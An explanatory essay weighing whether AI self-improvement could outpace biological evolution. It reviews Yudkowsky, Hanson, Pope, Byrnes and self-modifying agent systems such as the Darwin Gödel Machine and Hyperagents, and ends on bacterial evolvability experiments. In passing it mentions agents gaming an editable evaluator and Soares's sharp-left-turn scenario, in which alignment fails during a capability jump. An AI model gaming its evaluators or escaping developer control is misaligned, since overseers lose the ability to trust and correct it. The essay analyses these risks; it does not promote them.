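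He thinks human progress has had the same structure. Writing and science changed how people think, but the brain still does most of the thinking, and nobody has redesigned it. An AI that fully understood its own source code could change every part of itself that searches. The machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but he thinks this matters little because no searching happens at those levels.

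In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement an AI gets when it reinvests its gains in thinking power in better algorithms or more hardware. Suppose each improvement makes possible another one k times as large. If k is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last. So an AI that can rewrite its own search will improve at an accelerating rate only if the returns on each improvement are high enough.

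In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection applied roughly constant pressure to the ancestors of humans and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each increment of improvement. This suggests that better brains were not becoming prohibitively hard to find, at least in one lineage. It is weak evidence about a mind searching for improvements to itself, and Yudkowsky concedes that such analogies are useful at best for qualitative predictions.

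In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky's dialogue about whether early humans would outpace evolution, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Chimpanzees could not acquire the changes that had improved human brains, so those changes spread only as humans did. But innovations among humans also spread by imitation and communication, which limits the lead of whoever has them first. Hanson asked why innovations would not spread between AIs in the same way.

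Yudkowsky answered that the gains would come from rewriting "brainware", and that a person cannot install an improved cortical algorithm. This explains why AIs might leave humans behind, but Hanson had asked why one AI would leave the other AIs behind. Hanson's objection weakens the case for a single runaway system more than the case for fast progress. If AIs copy each other's improvements, the leader's advantage shrinks, but all of them have more improvements to build on.

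### What evolving software could inherit

Szathmáry and Watson argued that evolution learns, and Szathmáry has also become a prominent supporter of the view that machines could outpace it. In April 2026 he, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the inheritance of acquired traits and improvement by design as two advantages over living things. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a news account of the paper in The Brighter Side of News, lists more.

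| Advantage | How it works in software | Closest counterpart in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Inheriting acquired traits | A system writes what it has learned into the version that others copy | Offspring generally do not inherit what a parent learned through its genes |
| Change by design | A language model works out which new function would help and writes the code | Random mutation |
| Combining trained parts | Developers or programs merge the weights of several models, or add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights | Sexual recombination |
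| Copying whole modules | A system finds working code elsewhere and adds it to its own | Bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other lineages |

Evolution did not leave all of this fixed. Bacteria already copy genes from distant relatives, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains. But a bacterium can use only the genes that happen to reach it and that work in its cell. A language model could borrow more widely and deliberately, by searching public code for the function it needs and adapting what it finds.

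These advantages are also mostly unrealized. According to The Brighter Side of News, the researchers accept that people still maintain the systems and that self-improvement so far happens inside sandboxes, which are closed test environments. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) continues their dispute with the philosopher Maarten Boudry about how firmly developers control selection, but the advantages in the table would apply with or without that control.

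Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, credit Farmer and Belin with arguing in 1991 that artificial organisms would evolve far faster than living ones because of the same two factors, inherited learning and design. Lo and Zhao test this with a mathematical model in which individuals choose between two actions, only one of which pays off in each generation. Under Darwinian evolution, everyone inherits a fixed tendency to choose the first action, and the population adapts as better-suited lineages outgrow the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, each individual also generates several variants of itself and keeps the best one.

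When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the right behaviour is rare at first. Trying more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. In the best case, the benefit grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 variants to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. On harder problems, the benefit approaches a ceiling.

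In this model, speed is the long-run rate at which a population closes the gap to the best behaviour. Inherited learning and self-directed search raise that rate, but they do not make it keep rising. The advantages that Müller and colleagues list could therefore make AI improve much faster than life did without making that improvement accelerate. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on a search procedure that gets better as it runs.

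### Biology's search procedure evolves too

Yudkowsky overstates the contrast with biology. Genes encode the enzymes that copy and repair DNA, so mutations can change the mutation rate. Bacteria that lose a repair gene, for example, can mutate a hundred times as often. Genes also influence where and how often chromosomes swap segments during sexual reproduction, and development evolves too. In the lineage comparison, changes to any of these are changes to the outer loop, and they happen within ordinary species, not only at the start of new epochs.

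Biologists call the largest such changes major transitions. John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight of them in 1995, defining them mainly as shifts in how life stores and transmits information, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The list includes cells, DNA and sex. Critics object that it mixes different kinds of event. The origin of complex cells, for example, merged independent organisms into a larger one, but human language did not. Still, few would dispute that evolution has "repeatedly reinvented itself", as Watson and colleagues put it.

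Chromosomes show how this can happen without foresight. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes how selection may first have favoured joining genes because linked genes replicate at the same time, which reduces conflict between them. Chromosomes only later made possible gene networks that separate replicating molecules could not have formed.

Much of Yudkowsky's contrast still holds. The changes on these lists affect how variation arises and how organisms pass it on, but not the test that variants have to pass, which is whether their carriers leave more descendants. An evolved mating preference helps determine which animals breed, but the preference itself spreads or disappears by the same test. A lineage also cannot examine its own mutation rate and set a better one. It has to wait for a mutation that changes the rate, and then for that mutation to affect later generations. The eight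 major transitions were also rare, averaging one every 500 million years over about four billion years.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The other half of the argument is that machines have no protected interpreter. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, comes closest to this ideal. It could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

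Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights never change, but the agent can edit the program. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. A run consists of 80 rounds of the following steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
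2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature, following instructions that the researchers wrote.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own program, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

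On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The models stayed the same throughout, so the gains came entirely from the rewritten programs. Newer models have since far exceeded these scores. One agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text, whereas the original could only view or overwrite whole files. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

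Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with the original agent making all the edits. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off. Better coding agents were evidently also better at improving coding agents, which is a limited form of the feedback Yudkowsky described. The archive also mattered. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench included two that scored worse than their parents, and a version of the system that always built on its latest agent made much less progress.

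The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the code around its language model, but it could not change the model itself, the benchmarks, the instructions for proposing features, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The frozen model is the most serious of these limits for Yudkowsky's argument. He discounted fixed levels where no searching happens, but here the model carries out the search by diagnosing the failures, proposing the features and writing the code.

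A test with other models shows how much the results depend on both the program and the model. The rewritten program solved 33.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with o3-mini and 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved only 19.0 per cent with the original program. This also supports Hanson's point about innovations spreading, since an improvement the system found while using one model worked with others without further search.

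### Letting the improvement procedure change

The Darwin Gödel Machine's success depended partly on the coincidence that editing an agent is itself a coding task, so agents that became better at coding also became better at modifying themselves. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not gain that ability. Three systems open more of the self-modification process to change: the one described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AIDE² in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and the one described in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026).

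| System | What it can change | What stays fixed or comes from people |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's program | Model, benchmarks, instructions for proposing features, choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | The program that solves tasks and the program that improves it | Model, tasks, evaluator, number of rounds, and usually the choice of parents |
| AIDE² | A research agent's program, including how it searches for solutions | Models, tasks, the agent that writes the changes, the rule for accepting them |
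| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and the evaluators that judge them | Human grades that anchor the evaluator, in the experiment on mathematical proofs |

Hyperagents are the most direct test of whether an editable improvement procedure helps. In coding, their scores on Polyglot rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, but the editable procedure brought no clear advantage. In predicting whether conferences had accepted particular research papers, they went from 0 to 71 per cent accuracy, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent. Self-editing thus replaced the manual work, but chance could explain its higher score.

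The team then tested whether the improvement procedure had improved. They took systems that had evolved on paper review and robot control, froze the part that makes improvements, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a grader for Olympiad mathematics solutions. The graders matched human grades 63 per cent of the time, compared with 0 for those made by the original, unevolved improver. Transferring only the evolved improver gave 62 per cent, and transferring only the part that solves tasks gave 10 per cent. Without being told to, the improvers had built records of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

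This is good evidence that a system can learn to improve other programs, but the comparison with 0 exaggerates how much. The initial graders scored 0 because they gave their answers in the wrong format, so fixing the format accounts for some of the gain. In a longer test of 200 rounds, with improvers free to keep editing themselves, the original improver largely caught up with the evolved ones. Systems that started from the original reached 61 per cent and systems that started from the evolved improvers reached 64, which is not a significant difference.

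Further self-editing also added almost nothing, since the frozen improvers had already reached 63 per cent in a quarter of the rounds. There may have been little left to gain, because a grader designed by human experts scored only 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that progress in their experiments levels off within a few hundred rounds, and do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

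In a smaller experiment, the system could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run it soon found a version of a standard rule that balances high scores against rarely tried options. The average score across paper review and robot control was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rules the system wrote, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. These differences could be due to chance, but the system did not find a better search rule than people had.

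AIDE² is the strongest example of speed. It is a research agent that improves code for tasks such as training models, and an outer loop rewrites the agent. In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version.

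But the engineers' agent wrote all the changes in this run, so the improver stayed the same throughout. The accepted changes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the gaps between them do not shrink. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the evolved agents as the improver. It continued to find improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was any better at finding them than the engineers' agent.

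The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluator, the part that corresponds most closely to natural selection's fixed test. In one experiment, a grader of mathematical proofs wrote its own marking criteria and evolved alongside the system that produced the proofs. This grader did better than fixed graders while using a third of the search resources. But an evaluator that can change can also get worse. In Lo and Zhao's model, searching harder under a mistaken evaluator only takes a system to the wrong behaviour sooner. The hyperagents team kept its evaluator fixed partly to stop agents from gaming it.

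Two surveys suggest that these limits are typical. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) covers other systems that revise their own search strategies and cautions that a system that can edit its improvement program may still be unable to edit the rules for evaluating and accepting changes. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a large share of the gains from self-modifying agents currently comes from better engineering rather than recursion.

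Zhang and colleagues argue that every real system has some fixed boundary, at least its hardware and its objective, and that the aim is to move that boundary outward. The first reports of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of hyperagents came less than a year apart, and in that time researchers made a previously fixed part of the procedure modifiable. That is extremely fast compared with the major evolutionary transitions, but the change was the researchers' decision.

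## The view that human evolution says little about the pace of AI

Yudkowsky took human evolution as weak evidence that better minds were not getting much harder to find. Some writers go further and conclude from the same history that AI could improve as abruptly as humans did. Sceptics reply that the human jump had a cause that is missing from AI development, so it is not evidence about AI.

### The sharp left turn

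The abrupt version is known as the "sharp left turn", a phrase from Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects some AI system to start working well far outside the conditions of its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. Humans similarly reached the moon even though natural selection had never favoured the ability to build rockets. He also predicts that the system's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, will fail at the same time, but this second prediction is not about pace.

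Soares cites the one case we have of general intelligence developing. Natural selection worked continuously on the ancestors of humans, yet the record changed sharply when humans arrived. With machines, people fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry more cargo. Soares distinguishes this from Yudkowsky's argument about self-rewriting AI, because humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

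In the lifetime comparison used in this dispute, evolution is the slow outer loop. It produced brains that learn much faster than genes change, and human abilities then grew at the speed of the brain's learning. Gradient descent could likewise produce a fast learner inside a neural network, and the network's abilities might then grow much faster than training alone could improve them.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes an earlier objection to this kind of reasoning from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. He argued that selection on chimpanzees mostly favoured things other than technology, science and culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these could go unused for a very long time. AI developers test their systems directly on useful work, so they are less likely to overlook such easy gains.

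### Pope's account of the human jump

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, proposes a more specific cause of humans' rapid gains in capability. In most species, each generation learns a great deal and loses nearly all of it at death. Only genes carry information forward, and they change only slightly from one generation to the next. Humans also pass on part of what they learn through culture. On this account, brains had long been fast learners, and culture let what they learned accumulate, so no sudden improvement in the brain was needed.

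Pope supports this with a rough calculation. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates in the time evolution takes to make one. If one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches later generations, culture makes about 126,000 updates for each one by evolution, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

The calculation counts updates but doesn't measure how much each one achieves. A brain update may be a trivial adjustment to a sound or smell, while a generation of selection can shift the frequencies of many genes at once. If one evolutionary update achieved as much as 126,000 of the surviving brain updates, culture would have no advantage. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, but he offers no measurement.

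He also counts only one brain and leaves out population size. A thousand people make 1.26 trillion updates in a generation, but most of them are learning the same language and skills, so culture does not gain a thousand times as much as it would from one person. A larger population also exposes more genomes to selection, so it is unclear whether including population size would raise or lower the ratio.

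The surviving share is an assumption too, and the ratio changes in proportion to it:

| Share of lifetime learning that survives | Cultural updates for each evolutionary update |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 |
| 1 in 100 million | 13 |
| 1 in 1.26 billion | 1 |

On these figures, culture outpaces genes even if almost everything learned is lost, which seems to make the argument safe but is hard to reconcile with the case of chimpanzees. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders, and it would be surprising if less than a millionth of what chimpanzees learn were passed on this way. By Pope's count, their culture should then have outpaced their genes by a factor of a thousand, and it did not.

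### Channels that animals already had

Critics of Pope similarly argue that if passing on more learning had such a large payoff, it is odd that only humans benefited, since other animals already had the means. Animals pass things on outside the genome in many ways. Parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers' hormones affect development in the womb, and young beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which suggests that monkeys could learn a lot by imitation.

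The critics suspect that an earlier change, such as symbolic language, fire or better cooperation, made it worthwhile to pass on more information. They compare language to a modem, which greatly increased how much data people could send over existing telephone wires. On this view, the human jump may have come from stumbling on something like a piece of software, and nobody knows whether a similar discovery remains to be made in AI.

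Pope's defence is that the older channels were full. They gave each generation a fixed head start over what its genes provided, but the head start did not grow. A small model shows why this matters. Suppose each generation learns an amount L for itself and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows, including what it inherited. The inherited stock then settles at

L × r / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the stock levels off at L, or one generation's worth of learning. At 0.9 it levels off at 9L, and at 0.99 at 99L. If r is 1, nothing is lost and the stock grows by L every generation without limit. This solves the chimpanzee puzzle, because a species can pass on much of what it learns and still have a culture that stays the same size. It also fits Pope's claim that brains improved smoothly while human abilities took off, since a small increase in r greatly increases the stock when r is close to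 1.

But the model doesn't explain what raised r in humans, which the critics say nobody understands. It also allows for a similar threshold in AI. One commenter on Pope's essay suggests that once an AI understands enough to judge which of its ideas are sound, it could build on its own insights without accumulating errors, and everything it had read would become more useful to it.

### Whether AI development has a similar store of lost learning

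Pope argues that AI would make a jump with the same cause as the human one only if developers built a learner inside their training process, gave it billions of times more computation than the process that shapes it, let it run without supervision, and then deleted it after every outer step. Developers do nearly the opposite, putting most of their computation into one large training run after tuning its settings on much smaller models. OpenAI made some of its predictions for GPT-4 from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

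Meta-learning also nests one loop inside another, but on a far smaller scale. According to Pope, MAML used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation.

Developers do often train a new model from scratch, which discards the computation that went into the old one. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times more computation than the last. If the factor is 10, all the earlier models together used only 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 per cent of what the newest one uses, so even perfect reuse would add only that much. If the factor is 2, perfect reuse would double the total. Both gains are far smaller than 126,000, though the discarded computation would add up if developers stopped scaling up and kept training from scratch.

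Since 2023, developers have begun training models to reason at length before they answer, which puts far more computation between one outer update and the next. This looks a little more like evolution, but Pope's count for one human generation is still over 12,000 times the length of a 100,000-step chain of reasoning. The model also starts each chain with everything it learned in earlier training, and developers can reward or penalise individual steps of the reasoning, whereas evolution has no access to an animal's thoughts.

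A more serious weakness is that Pope's calculation covers training runs but leaves out what models learn in use. A deployed model may work out something new in thousands of separate sessions and keep none of it unless developers save the results and train on them. Without that step, each session is like a short life whose learning is lost at the end.

### How much evidence is left

Pope concludes that if we understand the cause of the human jump, and AI development lacks it, we should stop citing human evolution in forecasts of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, thinks this goes much too far. He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as a sign that AI would develop gradually too. If a gradual history would have lowered the odds of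 a jump in AI, the actual history must raise them.

In a comment under Mowshowitz's essay, Pope restates his case in terms of probability. Soares's argument requires that learning processes generally tend to produce sudden jumps. The human jump is evidence of such a tendency only if the jump would have been unlikely without it. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because culture was bound to cause one once it could accumulate.

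Both arguments are valid, and the disagreement comes down to how confident one is in Pope's explanation. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of it, and thinks that if it is wrong, a jump without any general tendency had only a 10 per cent chance. The overall chance of a human jump without the tendency is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

against 1 with it. Someone who started at even odds on the tendency should move from 50 per cent to 52. A person who is only 50 per cent sure of Pope's explanation gets 0.55 in place of 0.91, and should move to 65 per cent. So Mowshowitz is right that the evidence is not zero, and Pope is right that it is small for anyone who accepts his history. Given how little is settled about why humans took off, something nearer the larger shift seems reasonable.

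The same uncertainty limits arguments for gradual progress. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds* reviews these arguments. It notes that people cite evolution both as an analogy for AI and as a contrast to it, and finds many of the arguments on both sides potentially quite weak.

### Byrnes on who designs the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, makes a different objection from Pope's in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). His objection is about where the learning algorithm of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come from. The evolution analogy holds only if an automated search does most of the design work and produces a learner that people don't understand, which then runs without the search. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and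 leave at most a few settings to automated search.

He therefore prefers to compare the genome to a program's source code, and learning during life to training. Evolution's only counterpart in this comparison is the engineers.

Part of his argument is about computing time. Automated search works well for something like an image classifier, which runs quickly and is too complicated to write by hand. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. If testing one candidate took a month, ten years of testing one after another would allow 120 trials. That might be enough to tune a few settings, but hardly enough to invent a new way of learning. Engineers facing such delays would study each result and work out what to change.

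Byrnes also expects a learner that emerges inside a neural network to run slowly. To sort a list, for example, the network has to use matrix multiplications, whereas a programmer would use the chip's fast built-in operations for comparing numbers. He thinks this could make the learner slower by several orders of magnitude.

Byrnes acknowledges that his argument would be weaker if training could produce a network that starts with broad knowledge and can also extend it indefinitely without further training. He doubts this because the two goals compete. A network that already encodes the contents of a biology textbook gains little in training from learning how to learn from one. Developers would also have to solve the problem of open-ended learning twice, in the training algorithm and again inside the network. Large language models do learn from their context, though, so the possibility deserves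 attention.

### Learning rules that machines discover

Byrnes's 2021 account of meta-learning is out of date. He wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm and that, as far as he knew, meta-learning had not produced state-of-the-art results with anything more radical than adjusted settings. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine search for the rule by which an agent learns from reward. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the discovered rule scored 13.86 on a benchmark of Atari games, higher than earlier rules that people had designed. The rule also worked on games that were not used in the search, and a search over more varied games found a stronger rule.

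Oh and colleagues report that the rule had agents make a new kind of prediction, which picked out upcoming events such as large rewards, so the discovery went beyond tuning. But people still chose the games and the general form of the rule. Agents that play video games are also cheap enough to train repeatedly, so Byrnes's argument from cost still applies to larger systems. It is also unclear how widely such rules work. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats it as an open question what happens when an agent using the discovered rule has to cooperate with a partner who is also learning.

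Language models have weakened another of Byrnes's assumptions, that a search would produce something opaque. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched over learning rules written as executable code. They banned several standard mechanisms to force the search towards unfamiliar rules, and the rules it found were competitive with established algorithms. Engineers can read and speed up ordinary code, so it need not carry the penalty Byrnes expected.

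Research agents such as AIDE² go further by reading results, proposing a change and testing it, which is close to what Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach. His forecast that people would do the designing is therefore failing, at least in part. His comparison of the genome with source code still holds, because deliberate changes to code still play the role that mutation played in evolution. But who makes those changes matters a great deal for the pace of AI, because human engineers work at a roughly constant speed, while AI engineers may get faster with every improvement.

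### Fast progress by another route

Pope thinks a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly goes far beyond human ability, could still happen if AI systems contribute to AI research. Progress would speed up sharply around the point where they contribute more than people do. A fast takeoff could also happen if AI systems gathered their own training data, for example by running a rapid cycle of biology experiments. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than what came before.

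Mowshowitz finds the distinction weak. He argues that people who work out how to teach others do much the same thing as AI systems that improve AI training, and that a culture that prepares lessons for children is producing training data. He also doubts that the effect would be small, and asks why research would not speed up by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed and in many copies. In his rough chronology, cultural transmission took tens of thousands of years, farming societies lasted millennia, industrial ones centuries and the information age decades, so a takeoff lasting a few years would fit the pattern.

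His question about speed, which does not depend on evolution, is the stronger part of his reply. The chronology is weaker because it mixes very different kinds of change and its pattern depends largely on the choice of milestones.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that science needs people to produce ideas, transmit them, select the good ones and keep building on those. Pope's account covers only transmission, which language models were already good at. Byrnes judged that the models available in January 2025 could not yet do the rest to any significant degree. AIDE² now does it in one narrow area, where scored tasks show which changes to keep. Mathematicians can also judge whether an idea makes sense before they have a proof, and Byrnes thinks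 an AI with such judgement in every field would advance much faster.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a story about Ev, an imaginary designer who finishes the human brain 100,000 years ago and then leaves. She returns to find nuclear weapons and video games, although the brain is essentially unchanged. Byrnes expects that she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years. This counts against the view that the jump in human abilities was a one-time gain from the arrival of culture, since people are still building on what they know.

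Commenters on Pope's essay also discuss how suddenly an AI could acquire this ability. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and passed the best human players within days. Another commenter replies that this kind of learning need not improve in bigger jumps than anything else in AI, and that developers had put little effort into it because training on existing text was more efficient.

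Experiments also take time, however clever the researcher is. One commenter imagines a person who spends a week planning an experiment with a 50 per cent chance of success, and an AI that plans one in an hour with a 75 per cent chance. If each experiment then takes three weeks to run, the person averages one success every 56 days and the AI about one every 28, so the AI is only twice as productive. Running more experiments at once would help the AI, if it had the computing power. Byrnes himself guessed in 2025 that the transition to open-ended learning would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

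## Whether the ability to adapt is selected for or arises as a by-product

Some meta-learning methods, such as MAML, train a network towards an explicit formula for learning quickly, whereas nobody wrote such a formula for evolution. This contrast doesn't hold across all of machine learning and biology. Large language models acquired in-context learning without anyone making it the target of training, and biologists have bred bacteria under a rule that kept whichever lineages managed to change.

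### Why selection on present fitness can miss evolvability

Suppose a mutation alters an animal's development so that later mutations are more often useful. The animal itself survives no better than its neighbours, so selection doesn't spread the mutation, which will probably disappear by chance. If the mutation also makes the animal slightly less likely to survive or reproduce, selection will tend to remove it before any benefit appears.

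Draghi and Wagner (2008) called direct selection for evolvability a controversial hypothesis. They cite two sceptical papers, by Sniegowski and Murphy (2006) and by Lynch (2007), on the confusion over the term's meaning and usefulness. Lynch, a population geneticist, argued that biologists had no compelling evidence that selection promotes modularity and similar features of gene networks, since mutation and chance can also produce them. In *Is evolvability evolvable?*, Pigliucci likewise writes that evolvability may be a result of natural selection or a by-product of other evolutionary processes.

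The ability to adapt can be substantial even when it arises as a by-product. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to detect whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina" contained a pattern of interest. The task never changed, so the simulation did not directly reward the ability to adapt. Some populations were selected only for correct answers, while others were also selected for shorter connections, as real nervous systems probably are, since wiring takes material and energy.

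After 25,000 generations, the networks penalised for their connections were much more modular than the others. They scored 0.42, against 0.18, on a standard measure that compares the share of connections inside modules with the share in random networks. The left and right inputs were in separate modules in 56 per cent of runs with the penalty and in none without it. The researchers then changed the question to whether either half contained a pattern. The penalised networks adapted in a median of 3 generations, and the others in 65. When the researchers ran the two questions in the opposite order, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

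In the retina networks, evolvability was a side effect of penalizing connections. The penalty helped create a clean division between the two halves, which was bound to help because the new task reused the same two sub-problems. In the logic circuits of Parter and colleagues, a penalty on complexity reduced evolvability because the circuits needed their spare gates to adapt.

Clune and colleagues suggest that a penalty on connections could produce the first modules and that selection for evolvability could then increase modularity, since such selection can act only once some lineages adapt faster than others. In their simulations, networks were most modular when they evolved under both a penalty on connections and changing goals.

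### How a slower lineage can win

Second-order selection favours a trait for its effect on later adaptation. A mutation that makes useful variation more likely will sometimes lead to a useful mutation in a descendant that carries it, and the first mutation can then spread along with the second. Wagner (2022) describes this selection as indirect and weaker than ordinary selection, and found little experimental evidence for it at the time.

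The two mutations have to stay together. They normally do in bacteria, which copy their whole genome. In a sexual species, genes on different chromosomes separate half the time in each generation, so after ten generations only about one in a thousand of the original pairings is left. The benefit also has to arrive before competitors displace the lineage.

Both conditions held in a population of *Escherichia coli* that Woods, Barrick and colleagues studied in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*. They revived a frozen sample from generation 500 of a long-running evolution experiment. The sample contained several distinct groups, one of which carried mutations that would later take over the whole population. The researchers called the members of that group the eventual winners and the rest the eventual losers, and they took two clones from each.

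The eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers and should have died out within about 350 generations. To test whether luck had saved them, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four clones and let them evolve for 883 generations, roughly as long as the two groups had originally coexisted. The first useful mutations to spread helped the winners' populations more, by 1.8 percentage points, but still left them about 4.5 per cent behind. By the end they were 2.1 per cent ahead on average. MAML's starting point in the earlier example also began behind and finished ahead.

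The winners prevailed because of a difference in a gene called *topA*, which affects how tightly DNA coils. The losers had a *topA* mutation that gave them a large immediate benefit but made later mutations in another gene, *spoT*, almost useless. When the researchers inserted one such *spoT* mutation into both kinds of bacteria, it gave the winners a large benefit and the losers no detectable benefit. Among clones from the end of the replays, 6 of 20 winners had acquired a *spoT* mutation on their own, and none of 20 losers had. The winners did not mutate faster, since four sequenced winner genomes had gained 16 mutations and four loser genomes had gained 15.

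The *spoT* mutation helped bacteria with the original *topA* gene about as much as it helped the winners. So in this respect the losers had lost some ability to adapt, in exchange for quicker progress at first, and the winners had gained none. Selection between the lineages preserved evolvability here but did not increase it. *spoT* also cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the winners' populations lacked the mutation. Science News' *In evolution, last really can be first* notes that the eventual winners did not overtake the losers in every replay, so chance still mattered.

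### Breeding bacteria for the ability to change

*Experimental evolution of evolvability*, by Barnett, Meister and Rainey, reports a three-year experiment that tested whether selection can also build evolvability. The experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that takes two forms in an unshaken glass of broth. One form makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface, while the other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other, because the mat offers a place to settle and the cells that settle there use up the oxygen, which favours cells that can reach the surface.

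Each lineage had to keep switching between the forms. The researchers started a culture from a single mat-forming clone, waited six days, spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the other form. If they found any, they used one to start the next culture, which had three days to produce mat-formers again. Since each culture began with one clone, the other form had to arise by a new mutation each time. A lineage that failed to switch went extinct, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. They ran four groups, which they call metapopulations, of eight lineages each.

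| Metapopulation | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Lost the DNA-repair gene *mutS*; mutation rate across the genome rose 300-fold |
| B | Evolved a mutation-prone site in one gene; mutation rate elsewhere did not change |
| C | Lost the DNA-repair gene *uvrD*; mutation rate across the genome rose 350-fold |
| D | Every lineage failed at the 48th switch, a mass extinction |

Metapopulation B went through 80 switches. At first its lineages changed form through mutations in many different genes, 84 in all, and many of these routes were dead ends. A lineage that switched by destroying its cellulose machinery, for example, might have no easy way to get it back. Gradually one regulatory gene came to account for 59 per cent of all switches. This gene stops the cell from making cellulose, so the cell forms mats when the gene breaks.

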